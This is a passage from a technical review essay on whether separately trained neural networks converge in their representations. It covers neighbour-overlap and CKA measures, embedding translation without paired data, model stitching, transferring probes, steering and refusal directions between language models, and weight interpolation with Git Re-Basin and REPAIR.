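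The highest overlap between vision and language was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours out of ten, so the agreement is real, but most neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

### Chance, scale and the dispute over convergence

Larger models can score higher by chance. If two networks each have $d$ activations that are independent random numbers, their CKA on $n$ inputs is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 activations, that is 0.8. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance score is lower, but it still tends to rise with width. Deeper models also have an advantage when researchers compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score, because there are more pairs to choose from.

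*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both effects. Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeatedly shuffled which caption belonged to which image and recomputed the highest score each time. They used these scores to set a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated representations would rarely exceed, then rescaled the real score $s$ to $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or to zero if it was below the threshold. Over 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

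In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then questioned the evidence from nearest neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 images, a car's ten nearest neighbours may include any vehicle, because the collection contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between neighbours for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, so the structure the models share is coarse. They also tested 55 language models. Recent ones no longer followed the original trend when ability was measured by reasoning benchmarks, but the trend partly continued on benchmarks closer to next-word prediction.

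In the latest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) fully defend neither side. They argue that the fall in neighbour overlap is at least partly an effect of scale, since ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a larger collection. They also show that correcting CKA for chance can itself remove a trend. For example, if the raw score rises from 0.50 to 0.55 between a small and a large model while the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the corrected score falls from 0.375 to 0.25. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end, instead of the best-matching pair, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They therefore consider convergence in global structure an open question.

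*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) offers another measure, based on the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and argues that this global structure converges too. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the measure adds little to neighbour overlap.

Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 for language models with random weights, against 0.612 for trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity between trained models to shared architecture and data statistics. A high CKA therefore isn't sufficient evidence of convergence, although this result doesn't explain why neighbour overlap rises with ability.

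The word "same" also needs a definition. Yao and colleagues note that if we count representations as the same whenever a linear map connects them, agreement on a finite sample can become trivial. With 4,096 activations and 1,024 inputs, a linear map can usually transform the sender's activations exactly into any targets. At the other extreme, models of different designs generally can't meet a requirement of equal distances.

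*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models converge to. Similar geometry doesn't settle that question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that settling it would require analyzing how a model uses its representations in actual tasks.

Most of this dispute concerns pairing a vision model with a language model, the hardest case for stitching. Models of the same kind agree much more closely. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions of images from the same ImageNet class, and the models' rankings of the distances between captions had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Vision and language models agreed closely only on coarse structure. CKA between them was 83 to 92% of its value for two vision models, while a rank correlation over all distances was only 51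 to 58% of its value for two vision models. CKA mostly reflects the directions of greatest variation, as in the four-input example, and three directions carried 80% of its weight here.

### Translating embeddings without matched examples

A stricter test of shared geometry is to translate between two models without being told which of their activations belong together. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings, the vectors that some models produce to represent a whole passage. Their method, vec2vec, starts with a million embeddings from each model, made from different texts. It trains a pair of translators, one in each direction, with several requirements:

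- A separate network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones.
- Translating there and back should return the original.
- Translation should preserve the inner products between embeddings.

The first requirement alone would not be enough, because a translator could produce realistic embeddings but assign them to the wrong texts. When Jha and colleagues removed either of the other two requirements, the translator for one pair of models almost never found the right match.

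With all of them in place, the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one for 82 to 100% of texts, across 20 ordered pairs of models. The average cosine similarity between the translated and correct embeddings was between 0.74 and 0.92. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training texts, the success rate ranged from 1 to 100%. Translation to or from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, succeeded for 0 to 72% of texts. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

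The translators were nonlinear networks, but a much simpler map is enough. Dar's mini-vec2vec groups each model's embeddings into clusters, then matches clusters across models by comparing how similar each cluster is to the others in its own model. The matched cluster centres serve as anchors for relative representations, which give a rough pairing of texts. The method fits a rotation to these pairs and repeatedly improves it. The final map is linear and close to a rotation. Dar reports that it matches or exceeds vec2vec with 60,000 embeddings instead of two million, on an ordinary processor.

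*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to images and text. Phillip Isola, who co-wrote the original hypothesis, is a co-author. Each method was scored by the share of candidates that lay closer to the translated embedding than the true match did, averaged over 21 pairs of vision and language models. A random map would score 0.5 and a perfect one 0. Their method, GeoWarP, scored 0.154, mini-vec2vec scored 0.223, and vec2vec was generally close to random. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, scored 0.0006. GeoWarP also classified 47.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without using any labelled or captioned images, compared with 10% for guessing. That is a strong result for a method that uses no pairs, but it recovers only the coarse structure that Koepke and colleagues describe.

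I find these results the most convincing evidence that some shared geometry exists, because neither labels nor matched examples could have introduced it. They mostly concern embeddings from the end of a model, where identifiability theory gives some reason to expect agreement. They do not show whether one network's upper layers could continue another network's computation from the middle.

### Which measures predict a successful stitch

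If a similarity measure could predict which layers fit together, researchers would not have to train a stitch for every pair. Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, developed a score for this purpose. They attach a linear classifier, or probe, to every block of both networks and compare the class probabilities that the probes produce. With $p_i$ for the sender's probabilities after block $i$ and $q_j$ for the receiver's after block $j$, the score is

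$$\Gamma(i,j) = \frac{\text{average KL}(p_i\,\|\,q_j)}{\text{average KL}(q_j\,\|\,q_{j+1})}$$

The numerator is small if the two blocks support similar predictions. The denominator is large if the receiver's next block changes the predictions a lot, which Sanyal and colleagues take as a sign that the block can compensate for a mismatch. A low score therefore suggests that the stitch will work.

They tested several measures on a small and a larger Swin transformer, two image classifiers of the same family. A method based on KL divergence recovered 88.9% of a list of good stitches, the error of direct matching recovered 33.3%, and CKA recovered 5.5%. Every percentage they report is a multiple of one eighteenth, which suggests that the list had 18 entries and CKA found one of them. The list came from a rule of thumb for pairing blocks that had worked well on these networks, not from a test of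 all possible stitches. In a broader comparison within the Swin family, $\Gamma$ correlated with the accuracy lost through stitching at 0.84, and CKA at 0.28.

These accuracies are from stitched networks that were trained for 50 more passes, so they do not directly show how well a stitch between frozen networks would work. The score also depends on labels. When Sanyal and colleagues trained the probes on shuffled labels, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.19. Computing CKA separately for each class raised CKA's correlation to 0.51.

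This dependence on labels explains both the score's success and its limits. A task-trained stitch needs the sender's activations to separate the classes, which the probes measure. But on Smith and colleagues' Correlated images, probes on the Colour and Digit networks could give nearly the same class probabilities. The score would then correctly predict a successful stitch between the two networks, even though they rely on different information.

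Schnaus and colleagues found that CKA accurately predicted which vision and language models GeoWarP could align without paired examples. GeoWarP can only rotate one set of embeddings onto the other, and CKA ignores rotations but penalises unequal stretching, so the two have similar requirements. CKA is a poor guide to whether a task-trained affine stitch will work, because the stitch can also stretch directions and discard useless ones.

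ReSi, a benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, tests more than 20 similarity measures on networks for which the correct ranking is known in advance, for example because some were trained on partly random labels. No measure was best across the vision, language and graph models.

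## Linear maps between language models and the directions they carry

An affine map between two language models' residual streams can either stitch the models together or carry a single probe or steering vector from one to the other. Carrying a direction is much less demanding, because the receiving model keeps its own lower layers and the map only has to preserve that direction.

### Stitching two sizes of the same model

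Chen and colleagues did both with pairs of models from the same family: two Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma-2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each pair, they trained one affine map up, from the smaller model's stream to the larger one's, and one map down. They used direct matching on activations from 180,000 web texts, because training on the next-token loss would have meant passing the training signal back through the upper layers of both models. With $a$ and $b$ for the two models' activations on the same token, the maps minimise

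$$\lVert T_\uparrow(a)-b\rVert^2+\lVert T_\downarrow(b)-a\rVert^2+\alpha\Big(\lVert T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(a))-a\rVert^2+\lVert T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(b))-b\rVert^2\Big)$$

averaged over tokens and coordinates. The first two terms make each map predict the other model's activations, and the last two penalise the maps for not inverting each other. A perfect inverse is impossible because the larger stream has more dimensions, but the penalty still improved the stitched models' predictions. To choose where to cut, Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in the smaller model and took the layer of the larger one whose activations correlated with it best.

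The table gives the resulting next-token losses. The percentages compare each loss with that of the model that finishes the computation.

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Large, down and back up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
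| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

When GPT-2 small feeds into GPT-2 medium, the loss is 11% above the medium model's but almost the same as the small model's. The map therefore preserved nearly everything, but the medium model's upper layers couldn't make up for what the small model's lower layers had not computed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model of a pair is consistently the bottleneck.

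This explains only a small part of the Gemma result. The 2B model's own loss is 0.16 above the 9B model's, but the stitched model's loss is 0.92 above the 9B model's, equivalent to a 60% fall in the typical probability of the correct next token. The difference in width doesn't explain the gap either. In the last column, the 9B model's own activations are mapped into the 2B model's narrower space and back before the 9B model continues, and the loss rises by only 0.30. Much of the gap must therefore arise because the 2B model's stream lacks information that the 9B model needs, or holds it in a form that an affine map can't translate. Direct matching may add to the problem, as it did at some layers of ResNet-20.

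In the other direction, the 9B model only has to supply what the 2B model would have computed itself. The 8.3% rise in loss suggests that the 9B model's stream contains most of that. For every pair, the percentage rise is smaller when stitching from the larger model to the smaller one, partly because the smaller model starts from a higher loss. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the absolute loss was lower when the small model fed into the large one.

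No larger model improved a smaller receiver, although Bansal and colleagues had seen such improvements between image networks. Direct matching may explain the difference, because it fits the map to reproduce the receiver's own activations, so the stitched model can hardly achieve a lower loss than the receiver alone.

### Two rules for carrying a direction

A steering vector $\delta$ shifts the activations, whereas a probe $w$ turns an activation vector $h$ into a score, $w^\top h$. Chen and colleagues therefore used different rules to transfer them between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives a short derivation of both rules.

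Suppose we have fitted a map in each direction, $h_B\approx M_{AB}h_A+c_{AB}$ and $h_A\approx M_{BA}h_B+c_{BA}$. Then

$$\big(M_{AB}(h_A+\delta)+c_{AB}\big)-\big(M_{AB}h_A+c_{AB}\big)=M_{AB}\,\delta$$

$$w^\top h_A\;\approx\;w^\top\big(M_{BA}h_B+c_{BA}\big)=\big(M_{BA}^\top w\big)^\top h_B+w^\top c_{BA}$$

The first line shows that moving $A$'s activations by $\delta$ corresponds to moving $B$'s by $M_{AB}\,\delta$, so we transfer a steering vector with the forward map. The second line computes the score that $A$'s probe would give by mapping $B$'s activations back to $A$ and applying the probe there. This is the same as applying $M_{BA}^\top w$ directly in $B$ and adding the last term, so we transfer a probe with the transpose of the reverse map. The last term is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect which inputs score higher.

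For example, let $B$'s activations be the same as $A$'s except that the first coordinate is doubled. Two inputs have activations $(3,4)$ and $(4,2)$ in $A$, and the probe $(1,1)$ gives them scores of 7 and 6. In $B$, the activations are $(6,4)$ and $(8,2)$. The reverse map halves the first coordinate, so the probe becomes $(0.5,1)$ and the scores are again 7 and 6. If we carried the probe forward like a steering vector, it would become $(2,1)$ and give scores of 16 and 18, which reverses the ranking. The two rules agree when the map is a rotation, because the transpose of a rotation is its inverse.

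### What transferred between model sizes

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions chosen from thousands, many of which people can interpret. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for writing it back into the stream, so carrying an autoencoder between models requires both rules. Chen and colleagues used the probe rule for the detecting directions and the steering rule for the writing directions.

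The transferred autoencoders were not good enough to use directly. The original left 11% of the variation in GPT-2 small's activations unexplained, while the transferred version left 39% unexplained in GPT-2 medium. For Gemma, the figure rose from 21% to 42%. The transferred autoencoders were more useful as a starting point for training. In the larger Pythia model, an autoencoder initialized with the transferred weights needed 30 to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variation than one initialized randomly, even counting the computation used for the stitch. This saving depends on already having a trained autoencoder for the smaller model.

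Chen and colleagues tested which features transfer by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different meanings. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version and semantic if it was active on only some. For example, a feature that responds to the last comma in a list is structural, and one that responds to food is semantic. In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, but semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. A concept like harmfulness is presumably closer to semantic, so it may transfer badly even when the average results are good.

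On eight yes-or-no classification tasks, probes trained on the smaller Pythia model's activations were on average about as accurate in the larger model as probes trained on that model. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features also worked for most tasks, but had to be retrained for tasks involving programming code or the language of a text.

Steering vectors gave much less even results across languages. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues subtracted the mean activation on English text from the mean activation on its translation. They used the resulting direction to steer Gemma-2 toward answering English prompts in that language. The table shows the percentage of answers in the intended language for some of the 20 languages. Without steering, this percentage was at most 1% for every language.

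| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Italian | 7 | 56 | 69 | 60 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |

Across all 20 languages, the 9B model answered in the intended language 32% of the time with its own vectors and 22% with vectors transferred from the 2B model. The transferred vectors' success varied sharply by language. They worked on more than half the prompts for six languages and on at most 4% for twelve.

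For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the transferred vectors did far better than the 9B model's own, which mostly failed. Chen and colleagues divide the transferred vector's success rate by that of the model's own vector and cap the result at 1, so all four languages count as perfect transfers. A high ratio can therefore come from a good transfer or from a poor baseline.

Transfer tended to work better for languages that were more common in the web texts used to fit the maps. If those texts rarely vary along a direction, that direction has little influence on the fit, so the map may translate it badly. The same problem could arise for harmful requests if they are rare in the fitting data.

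Chen and colleagues got weaker results when they moved vectors for following formatting instructions between the chat versions of Gemma-2. They suspect this is because they computed these vectors at the end of the prompt, after special markers that set off the user's turn. The text used to fit the maps had no such markers. This is a second reason for caution about safety directions, because researchers often compute refusal directions at the same position, and maps fitted only on ordinary web text may transfer them poorly.

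### Probes and steering vectors across model families

The models in each of Chen and colleagues' pairs were trained on the same data. Sadeghi and Becker tested models from three developers: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. They fitted linear maps between the models on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts and used these maps to carry directions for truthfulness and for positive sentiment from one model to another.

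Even within one model, the best probe is not the best steering vector. The usual steering vector is the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. A good probe also has to discount directions in which examples of the same class differ a lot from one another. Sadeghi and Becker compared a series of directions

$$w_\lambda\;\propto\;(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

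where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches $\Delta\mu$. They set the strength of each steering vector so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For both concepts in all three models, steering worked best closer to the mean difference than probing did. In Gemma, the mean difference gave a true answer a higher score than a false one only 60% of the time, against 97% for the best probe, yet adding it to the activations still made true answers more likely.

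Sadeghi and Becker then transferred directions between all six ordered pairs of models. Transferred probes retained 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. Transferred mean-difference vectors retained 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the receiving model's own vectors, a smaller share than the probes retained in 11 of 12 comparisons.

Using the wrong rule often destroyed the transfer. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred Gemma's mean differences to Llama and Qwen with the steering rule, they had 62 to 81% of the effect of those models' own vectors. With the probe rule, they had between −13% and 7%. Probes transferred to Gemma kept 86 to 91% of their performance with the probe rule and at most 17% with the steering rule. When Sadeghi and Becker restricted the map between models to a rotation, probes transferred about as well as before in ten of the twelve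 comparisons. This fits the earlier evidence that text embeddings from different models are related by something close to a rotation.

The advantage of probes over steering vectors is less certain than their lead in 11 of 12 comparisons suggests. The comparisons involve only three models, so they are not independent. Part of the advantage comes from the scale, since a nearly perfect probe can get noticeably worse without losing much accuracy. On a scale that corrects for this, probes kept 65 to 79% and were ahead in nine comparisons. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts much less well than ordinary text, so the maps may account for some of the loss in steering. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance.

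A third concept, admitting ignorance, is closer to refusal. Sadeghi and Becker computed a direction that makes a model answer "I don't know" to trivia questions, and tested it on questions that the model had got wrong and answered inconsistently. Qwen's own vector raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 30 percentage points. Gemma's vector, carried into Qwen, raised it by 24 points, and Llama's raised it by 12. Llama's vector therefore had 40% of the effect of Qwen's own, but only 3 points more than a random direction with an equal side effect, which raised the share by 9 points.

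### Carrying a refusal direction to another model

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many chat models depends largely on one direction, the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, used this finding to strengthen refusal by a permanent change to the weights, which they call rank-one safety injection. They compute the refusal direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests and scale it to length 1. With $\hat s$ for the result, they change every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream to

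$$W' = W+\alpha\,\hat s\,\bar w^\top$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For an input $z$, the matrix now adds an extra $\alpha(\bar w^\top z)\,\hat s$ to the stream. The number $\bar w^\top z$ is the average entry of the matrix's ordinary output, so the size of the push varies with the input, and its sign can too.

The method worked well with a model's own direction. Yi-6B-Chat's refusal rate on 550 harmful requests rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell only from 99.6% to 97.7%. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 90.4% to 99.3%, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell further, from 98.6% to 91.4%.

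Abu Shairah and colleagues also swapped directions without a map between Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, whose streams have the same width. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on three collections of harmful prompts, so lower is better.

| Receiver and test | Original | Own direction | Other model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, DAN | 32.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 14B, HarmBench | 7.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
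| 14B, WildJailbreak | 81.2 | 43.9 | 34.5 |
| 32B, DAN | 42.0 | 21.7 | 28.7 |
| 32B, HarmBench | 18.4 | 12.2 | 12.5 |
| 32B, WildJailbreak | 83.3 | 72.6 | 76.9 |

The 14B model resisted attacks at least as well with the 32B model's direction as with its own. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the 32B model may have learned a more distinct representation of safety. It's surprising that the swap worked at all, because two separately trained models have no obvious reason to use the same coordinates, and two unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The two models may share more of their training history than their sizes suggest, or many different directions might have made them more cautious.

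Abu Shairah and colleagues did not report results for a random direction of the same strength, which would have helped decide between these explanations. They also did not report how many harmless requests the models still answered after the swap. Scores on six general benchmarks changed little (the largest drop was 2.1 points), but a model can do well on multiple-choice questions and still refuse too many ordinary requests.

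Studies that fit a map between the models have better controls. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* that learned maps can carry safety-related steering vectors from smaller models to larger ones. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) asked whether this also works for harmful actions, using models that could call tools, for example to search records or publish content. They counted harmful calls because a model sometimes refuses in words and makes the call anyway.

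Bonás and colleagues computed a direction associated with harmful tool calls in each smaller model. They carried it into a larger model of the same family with a linear map fitted only on harmless tool-use tasks, then shifted the larger model's activations away from it. On 40 test scenarios in five languages, harmful calls fell by 7.7 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and by 35.2 points in Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen3.5-27B had made no harmful calls when they tried to set the strength of the shift, so there was nothing to reduce.

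Random directions of the same strength changed the larger models' rates by at most 1.6 points, so the effect was probably not due to the size of the disturbance alone. Accuracy on ordinary tool-use tasks changed by between −2.8 and +1.2 points across all the interventions tested, so the models had not stopped using tools.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Language models judged which calls were harmful, and for Llama-3.1-70B the reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge. The direction came from the smaller model, but Bonás and colleagues still had to test the larger model on other harmful requests to choose how strongly to apply it.

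*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) carries refusal directions between different architectures, including RWKV-6 and Zamba2, which are not standard transformers. Among other things, it tests whether amplifying the carried direction helps a model resist prompts designed to get around its safety training. Its maps are fitted to activations on both harmful and harmless prompts. A map that fits both groups well will send the difference between the sender's group averages close to the difference between the receiver's, which is the receiver's own refusal direction. The map itself could therefore produce the agreement that the experiment is meant to test, much as stitches trained on labels did for image networks.

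The study has two controls for this. One sends a random direction through the same map and removes any part of the result that lies along the receiver's own refusal direction. The other restricts the map to a rotation. Even with that restriction, the carried direction influenced refusal in every non-transformer model tested, and a random direction had much less influence. This is good evidence, but a rotation can still send any single direction to any other, so some of the risk remains when the rotation is fitted on harmful and harmless prompts. Maps fitted on neutral or harmless text, like those of Sadeghi and Becker and of Bonás and colleagues, are safer.

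### How much of the safety training a direction carries

If a map is fitted without harmful requests and the direction it carries still reduces harmful behaviour far more than random directions do, the receiver must have something that responds to that direction. The result for Llama-3.1-70B meets this standard, so the larger model has a usable counterpart to the smaller model's direction, though it may differ from the direction we would compute in the larger model itself. When Sadeghi and Becker carried sentiment vectors into Gemma, the resulting vectors were nearly perpendicular to Gemma's own vector or pointed slightly away from it, yet had about 70% of its effect.

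Unlike a safety fine-tune, a steering vector can't by itself teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. As a simple model, suppose the receiver refuses a request $x$ when a score $u^\top h(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Adding a vector $v$ gives

$$u^\top\big(h(x)+v\big)=u^\top h(x)+u^\top v$$

so every request's score rises by the same amount, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold. Take two harmful requests with scores of 5 and 2, two harmless ones with scores of 1 and −1, and a threshold of 3. A push of 1.5 makes the model refuse both harmful requests and neither of the harmless ones. A push of 2.5 makes it refuse one of the harmless ones too. If a harmful request had scored below a harmless one, no push could have separated them correctly. The receiver's own layers have to rank the requests, and the transferred vector only changes where the line falls.

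One remedy is to use a probe to choose when to steer. Sadeghi and Becker tried this within single models for the "I don't know" direction. In Llama, steering on every question made the model abstain on 7% of the questions it had answered correctly. Steering only on questions the probe flagged lowered this to 2% and kept 65% of the benefit on uncertain errors. Probes transfer fairly well between models, so it might be possible to transfer both the probe and the direction to a new model, but Sadeghi and Becker did not test this.

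Abu Shairah and colleagues' experiments with Dolphin models, which were trained to comply with nearly everything, also show how much depends on what the receiver can already do. One of these models, based on Qwen2.5-3B, refused 50% of harmful requests. Injecting a direction computed while an added instruction told the model to refuse such requests raised the refusal rate to 86%, even with the instruction removed for the test. Injecting a direction computed without the instruction lowered the rate to 34%. In that case, the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests overlapped considerably, so their difference was not a useful refusal direction.

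Injecting a direction also did little to repair safety training that later training had damaged. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 99.8% of harmful requests, but only 82.7% after further training on an ordinary instruction dataset. The injection raised the refusal rate to 85.5%. If one direction contained everything the safety training had added, we would expect a fuller recovery.

A handful of directions may not fully describe refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) tested sets of up to five directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and found that they missed part of refusal in general contexts. These contexts include instructions to refuse harmless requests, so the result doesn't establish how many directions safety refusals alone would need.

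Grant (2025) points out in *Model Alignment Search* that a one-way map can succeed by producing only a few activations that are sufficient for the behaviour, as with the stitched noise clusters. The map can also draw on parts of the sender's activations that don't affect the sender's own behaviour. Grant's alternative finds the part of each model's activations that affects behaviour and exchanges it in both directions. A refusal direction that passed this two-way test would be better evidence that two models decide to refuse in the same way than one that was only mapped from a small model to a large one.

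## Interpolating between the weights of independently trained networks

Stitches and steering vectors carry activations from one model to another without changing the weights. Interpolating between the weights is a harder test, because the two networks have to be compatible in every layer at once. When interpolation works, it does so without a trained map between the networks, so it looks like better evidence that they compute in the same way.

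### The loss barrier

Take two networks of the same design with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and mix every weight in the same proportion, $(1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B$. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from $A$ to $B$. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the level we would expect from the two ends:

$$\text{barrier}=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\Big]$$

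If two networks have losses of 0.3 and 0.5, we would expect a loss of 0.4 halfway between them. If the halfway network has a loss of 2.1, the barrier is at least 1.7. For cross-entropy, this means that the typical probability of the correct answer is 5.5 times lower than expected. Some teams subtract the average of the two losses rather than interpolating between them, which makes little difference when the two networks have about the same loss.

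Two networks whose barrier is close to zero have linear mode connectivity. The barrier measures only the worst point on the line, so it doesn't show whether the loss falls below that of both networks elsewhere, which matters for the results on language models.

### Curved paths and a conjecture about permutations

Independently trained networks usually have a high loss barrier between them. In 2018, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*) and Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*) found curved or bent paths around this barrier, with almost no rise in loss. These paths are weak evidence of a correspondence between the two networks, because the bend is a full set of weights trained on the task.

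In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that the loss would also stay low along straight paths between trained networks if we first put their hidden units in matching order. If so, most trained networks would lie in a single low-loss region once reordered, and the barriers between them would come from the arbitrary order of their units. Their evidence was indirect: a statistical test could not distinguish the barriers between separately trained networks from those between random reorderings of one network.

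Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) pointed out in *Git Re-Basin* that this would also be true if trained networks fell into many incompatible groups with barriers between all of them. Supporting the conjecture directly requires finding the reordering that removes the barrier.

### How Git Re-Basin matches units

Trying every ordering is hopeless. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about $10^{3498}$ of them, and ResNet-50 has about $10^{55109}$. Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three ways to search. The one that others have used most is weight matching, which needs no data. It reorders $B$'s units to bring the two sets of weights as close together as possible:

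1. Start with all of $B$'s layers in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer and hold the order of every other layer fixed.
3. Score each pair of units, one from $A$ and one from $B$, by multiplying their corresponding incoming and outgoing weights and adding up the products.
4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder $B$'s layer accordingly.
5. Go through the layers repeatedly until nothing changes.

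With $W_\ell$ for the weights leading into layer $\ell$ and $P_\ell$ for its ordering, the table of scores in step 3 is

$$W_\ell^{A}\,P_{\ell-1}\,(W_\ell^{B})^\top+(W_{\ell+1}^{A})^\top P_{\ell+1}\,W_{\ell+1}^{B}$$

Take the earlier toy networks, whose two hidden units are in opposite order. $A$'s first unit has incoming weights $(1,0)$ and outgoing weight 1, and $B$'s first unit has $(0,1)$ and −1. Their score is $0-1=-1$. The score of $A$'s first unit with $B$'s second is $1+1=2$. The full table is

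$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Swapping $B$'s units gives a total of 4 and leaving them in place gives −2, so the algorithm swaps them.

A standard algorithm solves step 4 exactly and quickly. Solving all layers together is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, so the layer-by-layer search may not find the best ordering. The search took 3 seconds for a small network and 33 seconds for ResNet-50. When Ainsworth and colleagues scrambled a network's units at random, the search recovered the exact original order in three or four passes.

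The other two methods use data. Activation matching pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs. The most compute-intensive method trains the ordering of units to lower the loss of the network halfway between the two, and it gave slightly better results than the others.

On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it once the networks were wide enough, which was the first such result for residual networks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, weight matching reduced the barrier by 67%, and the averaged network classified 51% of the images correctly, compared with 76% for a standard ResNet-50.

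### Narrow networks and shrinking activations

Weight matching fails on networks of ordinary width. ResNet-20 needed 32 times its standard width, and VGG-16 needed four times. Ainsworth and colleagues also list failures with networks early in training, VGG networks on MNIST, some small networks trained with a badly chosen learning rate, and ConvNeXt, a design with unusually few permutation symmetries. They acknowledge that a suitable ordering may exist even when the search fails to find one, and a failed stitch is inconclusive in the same way. They also suspect that the layers of two narrow networks may be related by a linear map that is not a permutation. This fits the stitching results of Godfrey and colleagues, in which an affine stitch did better than reordering and rescaling alone.

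Part of the barrier has a more mundane cause, which Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) identified and corrected in *REPAIR*. Suppose two matched units each have activations with variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$. Their average has a variance of only

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 87% of its normal value. If this happened at each of 20 layers and nothing restored the scale, about 6% of the original standard deviation would remain. Upper layers adjusted to normal activations would then receive an almost constant input, even if every unit were matched correctly.

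REPAIR shifts and rescales each unit of the mixed network so that its mean and standard deviation match the weighted average of the values in the two originals. This requires some input data but no labels. Batch normalisation standardises activations using stored averages, and in networks that use it, recomputing those averages after mixing has a similar effect. Ainsworth and colleagues did this for ResNet-50. Layer normalisation computes its statistics separately for each input, so networks that use it are easier to merge. REPAIR also made matching work for some networks without normalisation.

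### Rotations for transformers

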